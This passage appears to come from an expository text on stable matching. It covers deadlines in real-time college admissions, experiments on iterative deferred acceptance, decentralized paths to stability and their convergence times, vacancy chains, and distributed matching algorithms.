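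Because every university ranks students by the same score, the only stable matching is the one that would result if students chose in order of score, as in a serial dictatorship. The staggered closing times only approximate this, since a single band can contain about 5,000 students, who may all still be changing their choices in its last hour. Chen and colleagues quote a 2022 news report about a student whose rank moved between tenth and eleventh at Beijing Normal University, which had ten places for the region. Her mother urged her to change her choice, but she kept it and got in.

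### Displaced at the last minute

Chen and colleagues model a deadline by stopping the procedure after a fixed number of rounds. Students claim their favorite university first. They move only if it rejects them, and then claim the best university whose cutoff they can beat. The example below has four universities, A, B, C and D, with one place each, and all rank the students in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Students 1 and 2 both rank A first and B second. Student 3 ranks B first and C second, and student 4 ranks C first and D second.

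| Round | New claims | A holds | B holds | C holds | D holds | Without a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 claim A, 3 claims B, 4 claims C | 1 | 3 | 4 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 claims B | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 3 claims C | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 |
| 4 | 4 claims D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Nobody |

If the system closes after two rounds, student 3 has just lost B and has no time to claim C. Student 4 benefits, because student 3 would have taken C from them in the next round. D stays empty, although student 3 would rather have it than nothing.

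Whenever the deadline helps one student, it leaves a student with higher priority without a place. Suppose student i ends up at a university that would have rejected them if the procedure had finished. Then some higher-ranked student j would have taken that place but did not get to claim it before the deadline. Student j either has no place or is still at a university they like better, which they too would have lost to someone ranked higher. If j is still at that university, the same argument applies to j. Because the number of students is finite, the chain must end with a student who has no place.

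The deadline therefore works like a gamble. Chen and colleagues calculate the odds for four students with random preferences and two rounds. Adding a deadline means the lowest-ranked student gets their first choice 27 per cent of the time rather than 25 per cent, but gets no place 29 per cent of the time rather than never. More generally, when preferences are random, a deadline can raise a student's chances of getting their first choice and of getting no place, but can only lower their chances of getting any other choice. A student who cares only about their first choice might prefer a deadline.

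If students knew each other's preferences, they could avoid the problem. The top-ranked student can secure her favorite university in the final round whatever the others do, the second-ranked student can then secure her favorite of what remains, and so on. With complete information, every equilibrium therefore ends in the stable matching, even with only one round. Real students don't have this information, so they have to guess who is about to displace them.

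Records from Inner Mongolia in 2018 suggest that many students guess wrong or run out of time. Of the 21,107 students on the science track, 47 per cent changed their choice in the final round, and 1,161 (5.5 per cent) ended without a place even though they had scored high enough for a university they had applied to earlier that day. The same happened to 325 of the 6,089 students in the humanities and social sciences (5.3 per cent). If these students preferred that university to having no place, they have justified envy and the matching is unstable.

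The true number of students with justified envy may well be higher, because the count leaves out everyone who retreated to a safe choice near the end. The count is also uncertain. The records do not identify students, so Chen and colleagues had to link the hourly snapshots by score, gender and ethnicity, and could have confused students who matched on all three. Students who missed out on these top-tier universities had another chance, because lower tiers fill their places afterwards.

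### Does a slower clock solve the problem?

Gong and Liang (2025), in *A Dynamic Matching Mechanism for College Admissions*, also study a system in which students share one priority ranking, but they assume that everyone gets enough chances to revise, at random moments. They prove that if students are rational and the chances are frequent enough, the probability of a stable and efficient matching can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. They therefore predict slightly less stability than under deferred acceptance with submitted lists. They also predict less efficiency than under immediate acceptance.

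Gong and Liang's laboratory experiment confirmed both predictions in a simple setting. In a more complex one, the real-time system was as stable as deferred acceptance and as efficient as immediate acceptance. It matched them because they did worse than they should have, so the result is better evidence that people struggle with long lists than that real-time choice works perfectly. Gong and Liang think their system works better in complex settings because students can choose sensibly without relying on their beliefs about other students.

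### One choice at a time

In *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism*, Bó and Hakimov (2022) propose a version closer to Gale and Shapley's.

1. Every student applies to one university. Each university holds its best applicants up to its capacity and rejects the rest.
2. All the universities publish their cutoffs.
3. Each rejected student applies to any university whose cutoff is below their grade. Students whom a university is holding may not move.
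4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no university rejects anyone.

Students cannot give up a place, as they can in Inner Mongolia, so the cutoffs only rise. If every student chooses their favorite among the universities still open to them, the result is the stable matching that is best for the students.

Choosing this way is an equilibrium. If all the other students do it, they behave as if they had submitted their true lists. Whatever applications the remaining student makes, in whatever order, also amount to a list. The outcome is therefore the same as under deferred acceptance with those lists, where a student cannot do better by submitting a false list.

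Applying in order of preference is not a dominant strategy, because other people may react to what they see instead of following fixed lists. Suppose Ana likes North best and South second, each university has one place, and Ben has a higher grade than Ana at both. West has just rejected Ben, who knows little about North and South and decides to apply where others do. If Ana applies to North first, Ben follows her there and displaces her, and she gets South. If she applies to South first, Ben displaces her there instead, and she can then take North, which is still free. This trick cannot work with submitted lists, because Ben has to fix his list before he sees any applications.

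In theory, students have a stronger reason to be truthful when they submit lists. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, tested this with 288 subjects at the Technical University of Berlin. The subjects competed in fixed groups of eight for one place at each of eight universities, with new preferences and grades in each of 20 rounds. Some universities admitted students on mathematics grades alone, some on language grades alone, and some on the average. A first choice was worth €22 and a last choice €1. Subjects could see each other's preferences but not each other's grades. A third of them submitted lists, a third applied to one university at a time with cutoffs displayed, and a third applied to one at a time without seeing cutoffs.

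| | Submitted lists | One at a time, with cutoffs | One at a time, without cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable outcomes, all rounds | 37.1% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Stable outcomes, last ten rounds | 47.5% | 76.7% | 68.3% |
| Truthful play, all rounds | 48% | 70% | 64% |

Contrary to the theory, most of the gain came from letting people choose one university at a time, and the cutoffs made no significant difference to stability. Bó and Hakimov attribute the gain to faster feedback on the common mistake of skipping a favorite university for fear of rejection and aiming for one that looks safer. A subject who chooses one university at a time finds out immediately if the safer one rejects them, while someone who submits a list sees only the final result and may repeat the mistake for many rounds.

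The finding may depend on the size of the market. A similar experiment by Flip Klijn, Joana Pais and Marc Vorsatz, with four students and four schools, found no significant difference in stability between lists and single choices. Their subjects also knew all the priorities. Short lists are easier to get right, which leaves less room for single choices to improve the result. But larger markets also need more steps, and the experiment in Berlin had no deadline, so it does not show whether the advantage would remain in a system that has to close after 11 hours.

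Feedback also leaves some mistakes uncorrected outside the laboratory. Kovac, Neilson and Raith (2025) studied college applicants who could change their choices as they learned about their chances. Bad news made applicants 11 to 23 per cent more likely to revise, and those most at risk of ending up without a place moved towards safer programs as the deadline approached. Yet many applicants ranked safer programs ahead of more ambitious ones, and about a quarter of all applicants might have done better just by reordering the same programs.

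### Finding out what one wants

Time lets people learn about their chances, and it can also let them learn about their own preferences. In standard matching theory, people know their preferences from the start, but in practice an 18-year-old who has never visited a city may have little idea whether she wants to study there.

In Germany, universities make the offers, and a student who gets several may keep them all for weeks. When a student turns one down, the place goes to the next applicant on that university's list. After 31 days, students who have not accepted an offer have three days to settle their rankings, and then a computer completes the match. Grenet, He and Kübler (2022), in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, use differences in when offers arrive, which depend largely on when each university finishes processing applications. Early offers do not expire while the student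 waits, and they do not come from more desirable programs. If students already knew their preferences, the date of an offer should not affect whether they accept it.

Students accepted early offers more often than later ones. The 2021 version of the study treats this as evidence against the assumption that students start out with fixed preferences and know what they are.

Grenet and his co-authors explain this by the effort it takes to learn about universities. Suppose three universities look equally good to a student, and she has time to look closely at only one. She picks the one that has already made her an offer, because effort spent on the others will be wasted if they reject her. There is an even chance that she likes it better than she expected, in which case she accepts. Otherwise she takes one of the other two when their offers arrive. The early university therefore gets her half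 the time instead of a third.

Their survey of students fits this explanation, but other causes could add to the effect. For example, a student with an early offer has longer to look for a flat and get used to the idea of going. The calculations seem sound. Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced the main results with the original software, then rebuilt the data from scratch in another programming language and reproduced them again. This rules out a simple coding error, but it does not explain why students prefer early offers.

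If researching universities takes effort, many students who submit lists will rank some universities almost blindly, because they must research every university before they know which ones will take them. Strategy-proofness does not solve this problem. The matching can be stable for the submitted lists even though some students would have ranked the universities differently had they researched them. Early offers help students decide which universities are worth researching.

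Allocation slows down when students hold more than one offer. In the psychologists' market, a few students who kept two offers brought the telephone calls to a standstill. German students are allowed to do the same, and each spare offer they keep is a place that somebody else is waiting for. A system that allows this needs weeks instead of hours, or some way to finish quickly.

Running admissions over time also helps when students can go to universities outside the system. A student who leaves for one of these frees a place, which can go to the next applicant if admissions are still running. If the match has already finished, filling the place requires a second round, as with New York's schools. Olivier De Groote and co-authors examine this problem in *Sequential College Admission Mechanisms and Off-Platform Options* (2025).

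Grenet and his co-authors recommend a hybrid, in which students receive some offers early and a central match settles the rest. Bó and Hakimov suggest something similar for systems like Inner Mongolia's. When time runs short, students would submit a ranked list and a computer would complete the remaining steps, so nobody would lose a place in the last ten seconds with no chance to claim another. Chen and colleagues doubt that the authorities there would accept this. Before the present system, parents besieged the admissions office for information, and some used personal connections to get it. Officials value a procedure that everyone can watch, and people couldn't watch a final stage carried out inside a computer.

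## Can agents reach a stable matching without a clearinghouse?

Even the real-time admissions systems have a central body that sets the rules and declares the result. Most job markets have no such body. People find jobs, leave them for better ones and lose them to better candidates, and any blocking pair can match at any time. Some sequence of these matches always leads from the current matching to a stable one, but a market can also keep returning to the same unstable matchings or take an extremely long time to reach a stable one.

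In this section, each resource has one place unless stated otherwise. When a blocking pair forms, the agent leaves any place they had, and any agent who held the resource's place loses it. An agent or resource left behind stays unmatched until a blocking pair that includes it forms.

### Going round in circles

Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Uncoordinated Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give an example with three agents and three resources.

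| Agent | Ranks resources | Resource | Ranks agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, A | A | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 1, 2, 3 |

At the start, agent 2 has B, agent 3 has C, and agent 1 has nothing. Each agent who moves goes to the best resource that would take them.

| Step | What happens | 1 has | 2 has | 3 has | Free resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | B | C | A |
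| 1 | 1 takes C from 3 | C | B | – | A |
| 2 | 2 leaves B for A | C | A | – | B |
| 3 | 3 takes A from 2 | C | – | A | B |
| 4 | 1 leaves C for B | B | – | A | C |
| 5 | 2 takes B from 1 | – | B | A | C |
| 6 | 3 leaves A for C | – | B | C | A |

After six steps the market is back where it started. This cannot happen under deferred acceptance, because an agent who holds a place may not leave it, so a resource's position never gets worse. In this cycle, B has its first choice, agent 2, but loses him in step 2 with nobody to replace him. Rejections are no longer final either, since B would have rejected agent 1 at the start but accepts her in step 4.

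The agents could have reached a stable matching after step 1 if agent 3 had taken A, which was free. They could also have reached one after step 2 if agent 1 had left C for B and agent 3 had taken C, which would have given everybody their first choice.

Donald Knuth noticed in 1976 that repeatedly matching blocking pairs can return a market to an earlier matching. Under his rule, when a blocking pair matched, their former partners had to match with each other. He asked whether some sequence of blocking pairs can always reach a stable matching, and under this rule the answer is no. *Reaching Stable Marriage via Divorces is Hard* (Chen, 2019) describes a counterexample by Tamura with four agents and four resources. Each matching in the sequence has exactly one blocking pair, so the sequence is forced, and matching the eighth pair restores the original matching. If former partners may stay single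 instead, matching four blocking pairs is enough to give every agent in this example their first choice.

### Why there is always a way out

Roth and Vande Vate (1990) proved in *Random Paths to Stability in Two-Sided Matching* that, from any matching, some sequence of blocking pairs leads to a stable one. The proof builds up a group in which no two members form a blocking pair and nobody has a partner outside it.

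1. Start with an empty group.
2. If an outsider forms a blocking pair with a member, the outsider joins and matches with the best member who would have them.
3. If this leaves another member without a partner, that member matches with the best member who would have them. This may leave someone else without a partner, who does the same, and so on.
4. If no outsider forms a blocking pair with a member, any outsider joins, along with their partner if they have one.
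5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until everybody is in the group.

If the newcomer in step 2 is an agent, step 3 is deferred acceptance inside the group. The resources' matches only improve, so the chain must end. If the newcomer is a resource, the roles are reversed and the agents' matches only improve. In both cases the group has no blocking pair when the chain ends. Once every agent and resource has joined, the whole matching is stable.

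Deferred acceptance is the special case in which nobody has a place at the start and the group begins with all the resources. The agents then join one by one and make claims, as in McVitie and Wilson's version.

Garg and Hu (2020) state in *Improved Paths to Stability for the Stable Marriage Problem* that this route takes at most 2n³ steps with n agents and n resources. Ackermann and colleagues found a route that takes at most 2n² steps. In its first phase, only agents with places may move, each to the best resource that would take them, and anyone who loses a place waits. Every move takes an agent up their list, so this phase ends within n² moves. Then agents without places may make claims too. No agent with a place can find a better one at this point, so nobody abandons a resource. Each resource's match can therefore only improve, which limits the second phase to another n² moves.

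If everybody starts without a place, the first phase is unnecessary. Agents who always go to the best resource that would take them then reach a stable matching within n² moves, in whatever order they act. The problem in the three-agent example arose because agent 2 started with a place and could get a better one.

Roth and Vande Vate's theorem also implies that random pairing eventually produces a stable matching. Suppose that one blocking pair forms at random at each step, and that each blocking pair's chance of forming is always at least some fixed positive number. From any matching, there is then some chance that the next steps lead to a stable one, so the probability of not having reached a stable matching shrinks to zero as the process continues.

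People's imperfect choices may help a market reach a stable matching. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) shows that a market can fail to reach stability if priority always goes to two participants who are each other's best available option. The random process works in general only because it sometimes forms a pair in which one member could have done better.

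### How long random pairing can take

Roth and Vande Vate did not ask how long the random process takes. Ackermann and colleagues proved that the time can grow exponentially with the size of the market. Their proof extends Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example to any number of agents. All agents rank the resources in the same circular order, but each agent's list starts one resource further along than the previous agent's. The higher an agent ranks a resource, the lower that resource ranks the agent. With n agents there are n stable matchings, one in which every agent gets its first choice, another in which every agent gets its second, and so on. The process therefore reaches a stable matching only when all agents hold resources of the same rank on their own lists.

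Suppose that 150 of 160 agents have their 40th choice, and that one agent and one resource are free. Many agents would leave their 40th choice for the free resource, and many resources would drop their agent for the free agent. At least 70 blocking pairs would reduce the number of agents with their 40th choice, while at most 11 would raise it or match the free agent with the free resource. A randomly chosen blocking pair is therefore much more likely to move the market away from stability than towards it.

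A large market of this kind can reach stability only through a long run of unlikely steps, so the number of steps needed is almost certain to be at least 2^(cn), where c is a positive constant. Ackermann and colleagues also construct markets and starting points from which reaching stability takes exponentially long even when randomly chosen agents always move to the best resource that would accept them.

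Other markets settle quickly. Suppose every possible match has a value, such as the revenue that a worker and a firm would share in fixed proportions, and both sides prefer matches with higher values. The two participants in the most valuable match are each other's first choice, so once matched, they never separate. The same is then true of the most valuable match among the remaining participants, and so on. There are at most n² blocking pairs at any time, so if all are equally likely to be chosen at each step, each of these n matches takes at most about n² steps to form on average, and the total is at most on the order of n³ steps. Rudov shows that the same limit applies when everyone on one side has the same ranking of the other, as when all universities use the same examination scores.

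### What one broken pair can do

Rudov also studies what happens after a small disturbance to a stable market. In Gale and Shapley's first example, agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, while A prefers agent 2 and B prefers agent 1. Suppose both agents have their first choice, and then agent 2 and B separate.

Two blocking pairs are now possible. Agent 2 could return to B, which restores the original matching. Agent 2 would also accept A for now, and A prefers agent 2 to agent 1. If that pair forms, agent 1 and B are free, and the market is in the mirror image of its previous position, one step away from the stable matching that the resources prefer.

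Let p be the probability that the market ends in the resources' favourite matching. If each blocking pair is equally likely, p = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − p), so p = 1/3. After one pair breaks, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that both agents end up with their second choice permanently.

Rudov proves that in most markets with several stable matchings, any unstable matching can lead to any stable one. The exceptions contain what he calls a non-trivial fragment. A fragment is a group, smaller than the whole market, that has equal numbers of agents and resources and a stable matching of its own in which every member prefers their partner to everyone outside the group. It is non-trivial if some of its members have different partners in different stable matchings of the whole market.

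Suppose everyone in Los Angeles prefers anyone there to anyone in New York, and Los Angeles has two stable matchings. Once they have settled on one, no disruption in New York can move them to the other. In a market without such a group, called a non-trivial fragment, participants can reach any stable matching after a single pair breaks up. In Rudov's simulations with random preferences, the share of markets with a non-trivial fragment never exceeded 20 per cent, and it fell once there were more than seven participants on each side.

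To estimate how often markets reach a distant matching, Rudov simulated 1,000 random markets of each size, all with several stable matchings, broke one pair at random, and followed 300 runs in each market. With 14 participants on each side, the market returned to the original matching in only 40 to 50 per cent of runs, and the other runs often ended far from it. The matchings that deferred acceptance produces were more fragile than stable matchings chosen at random.

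These results matter less if, as seems likely, most real markets have few stable matchings. A market with only one must return to it in the end, but Rudov shows that this can also take exponentially long. Take any market with a single stable matching, and let everybody in it prefer the original participants to newcomers. He proves that it is possible to add a small share of newcomers, say 1 per cent, in such a way that

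- the new market still has only one stable matching, and the original participants have the same partners in it, but
- if even 1 per cent of participants are not with their stable partners, the market almost certainly needs exponentially many steps to recover.

The newcomers slow the recovery because every newcomer prefers an original participant to their own stable partner, and an original participant who has lost a partner will accept a newcomer for now. One unmatched original participant can therefore break up any of the newcomers' pairs.

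The theorem allows some blocking pairs to be more likely than others, provided that none is more than some fixed number of times as likely as another. It shows that every market is close to a slow one, but not that a typical market is slow. The simulations suggest that many markets are slow. Even in random markets with one stable matching, breaking a single pair usually led the market far from stability, and many participants spent a long time with the wrong partner. The simulated markets were too small to establish whether the delay grows exponentially.

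If real markets behave like this, economists should be careful about assuming that the matches they observe are stable. Many studies rely on that assumption to work out what workers and firms want.

Random pairing may exaggerate the danger because it assumes that people eventually act on every opportunity. In *Stable Matching with Deviators and Conformists*, Glitzner, Kwanashie and Manlove (2026) note that a hospital with plenty of staff may call better candidates after a match, while another may never do so. A planner who knew who was likely to act could ignore the other blocking pairs and perhaps fill more places than any stable matching does. Finding such a matching may be impractical, however. Glitzner and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a maximum-size matching in which nobody likely to act is in a blocking pair.

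### Filling vacancies in order

Some disturbances are much easier to repair. *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration in Senior-Level Labor Markets* (Blum, Roth and Rothblum, 1997) studies markets in which workers retire and firms create new posts. If the matching was stable beforehand, every new blocking pair must include a firm with a vacancy, because a firm that still has its worker could not attract anyone better before, and the remaining workers are no easier to attract now.

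The market can therefore continue deferred acceptance from its current matching, with the firms that have vacancies making the offers. When a worker leaves a firm to accept an offer, that firm has a vacancy and starts making offers too.

Suppose firms X, Y and Z employ workers 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and worker 4 has no job. All the firms rank the workers 1, 2, 3, 4, and all the workers rank the firms X, Y, Z. When worker 1 retires, X hires worker 2, Y hires worker 3, and Z hires worker 4. Every remaining worker is better off, and every firm has a worker it ranks lower than the one it had before. Blum and colleagues prove that retirements and new posts never leave a remaining worker worse off or an existing firm better off.

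The result does not depend on which firm makes the first offer, or on whether firms fill vacancies as they arise or at the end of the season. Each worker ends up with either the job they already had or the worst job they could get in a stable matching of the new market, whichever they prefer.

Sociologists had been studying such chains of vacancies for decades. Harrison White found that among Protestant pastors, a retirement from a large church set off a longer chain than one from a small church. Large churches usually hired pastors from other churches, while small ones often promoted an assistant. Since sociologists could not observe anyone's preferences, they treated the chains as random. Blum and colleagues show that the order of offers need not contribute to that randomness.

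This repair works because vacancies appear on one side only and firms fill them in order of preference. When a pair breaks up, it leaves someone free on each side, and both can draw others away from their partners. Random pairing also lets firms hire out of order. Firm X could hire worker 4, drop him for worker 3, and then drop her for worker 2, putting each dropped worker out of work.

Firms and workers may also have reasons not to follow the procedure. A worker can sometimes gain by rejecting an offer better than their current job, for the same reason that the side receiving claims can gain by submitting a false preference list. Even so, Blum and colleagues find a natural class of equilibria in which the outcome is stable under everyone's true preferences.

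### Offers from people who think ahead

Laboratory markets suggest that people who can make offers freely do better than random pairing would. Federico Echenique, Alejandro Robinson-Cortés and Leeat Yariv ran markets in which all participants knew one another's preferences and nobody had a partner at the start. Rudov reports that most of these markets ended in a stable matching. When a market had several stable matchings, the most common result was a compromise between the two sides, like the matching in Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example that gives everybody their second choice.

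Starting with no partners may have helped, since a market of agents who choose well settles quickly from that start. Knowing everybody's preferences probably helped too. Ferdowsian, Niederle and Yariv (2025) note in *Strategic Decentralized Matching* that laboratory markets in which people know only their own preferences often fail to become stable.

Their theory helps explain why. In each period of their model, a firm without an outstanding offer can make one. Workers can accept, reject or hold offers, and may hold several at once. Preferences are aligned, meaning that one set of values for the possible matches can represent both sides' rankings. As a result, there is only one stable matching.

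If all firms and workers know each other's preferences, the stable matching is an equilibrium, though there may be other equilibria. If they know only their own preferences but don't mind waiting, following deferred acceptance is also an equilibrium. They may fail to reach a stable matching when they don't know each other's preferences and also want to match soon.

An impatient firm may be tempted to skip the top of its list. Suppose firms A and B both prefer worker 1 to worker 2, and both workers prefer A. Under deferred acceptance, B makes an offer to worker 1, loses him to A, and hires worker 2 a period later. If B foresees this, it does better to make worker 2 an offer at once. Doing so is harmless in this case, but it changes what others can infer from the timing of an offer.

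A firm can exploit what workers infer from its offers. Suppose a worker has learned that a firm makes him an offer in the first period only when the stable matching pairs them. The firm can then make him an early offer even when it doesn't, and he may accept because he wrongly believes that nothing better is coming. In some markets, no equilibrium always produces the stable matching.

The problem disappears when people are patient enough and others could have a wide enough range of preferences. An early offer could then have so many explanations that it reveals little. In Ferdowsian and colleagues' simulations, strategic offers also led to stability much faster than random pairing did. But aligned preferences rule out the cycles that slow other markets, so the comparison may overstate how quickly decentralized markets in general reach stability.

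### Agents that exchange only messages

Computers in a network can follow instructions exactly, so they can run deferred acceptance without a central machine by sending each other claims and rejections. The difficulty is that this can take many messages.

Even checking that a matching is stable can require a lot of communication. Each agent has a list of the resources they prefer to their own, and each resource has a list of the agents it ranks above its own. The matching is stable if no agent and resource are on each other's lists. With n agents and n resources, there are n² − n pairs to check, and either side could prefer any of them. Determining whether both sides prefer any of the same pairs is known in computer science as the set disjointness problem. In the worst case, the two sides must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of pairs, even if they may use random choices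 and make occasional errors.

Yannai Gonczarowski, Noam Nisan and co-authors used this connection to prove that finding a stable matching also takes on the order of n² bits of communication in the worst case. Deferred acceptance comes close to this limit, since it needs at most n² − n + 1 claims and naming one of n resources takes about log₂ n bits. No other method can therefore improve on its worst case by more than a factor on the order of log n. Deferred acceptance usually needs far fewer bits. With 1,000 agents and random lists, it takes about 7,500 claims of ten bits each, or 75,000 bits, whereas n² is a million.

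A network may also have too little time to finish, because one claim can set off a chain of rejections that reaches every computer. Patrik Floréen and co-authors showed in 2010 that stopping early leaves few blocking pairs if lists are short. Suppose that no list has more than d entries, that an agent and a resource are either on each other's lists or on neither, and that the procedure stops after r rounds.

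- Every resource that an agent prefers to their current place has already rejected them for someone better. Only agents who have just lost out and still have resources to try can therefore be in a blocking pair. Call their number U.
- The number of agents still searching never rises from one round to the next, so each of the r rounds had at least U rejections.
- A resource receives at most d claims and keeps one, so it rejects at most d − 1 agents. If M resources hold an agent at the end, there have been at most (d − 1)M rejections. U is therefore at most (d − 1)M/r.
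- Each of these agents has at most d − 1 resources left to try, so there are at most (d − 1)²M/r blocking pairs.

With lists of up to five entries, 160 rounds leave at most one blocking pair for every ten matches, whether the network has a thousand computers or a billion. As with the deadlines in university admissions, the harm is concentrated, because every agent in one of these pairs has no place. A computer can try again in the next run, though a student can seldom do so.

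The internet company Akamai uses a variant of deferred acceptance to assign web traffic to its servers, as MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) describes. Its earlier optimization methods became too slow as the network grew. By 2010 it had more than 65,000 servers and handled over 800 billion requests a day. A system like this can rank servers for each request by response time, and rank requests for each server by the cost of serving them. One company sets both rankings, so there are no private deals between servers and requests. A blocking pair only means that moving some traffic to another server would give a better match by both rankings.
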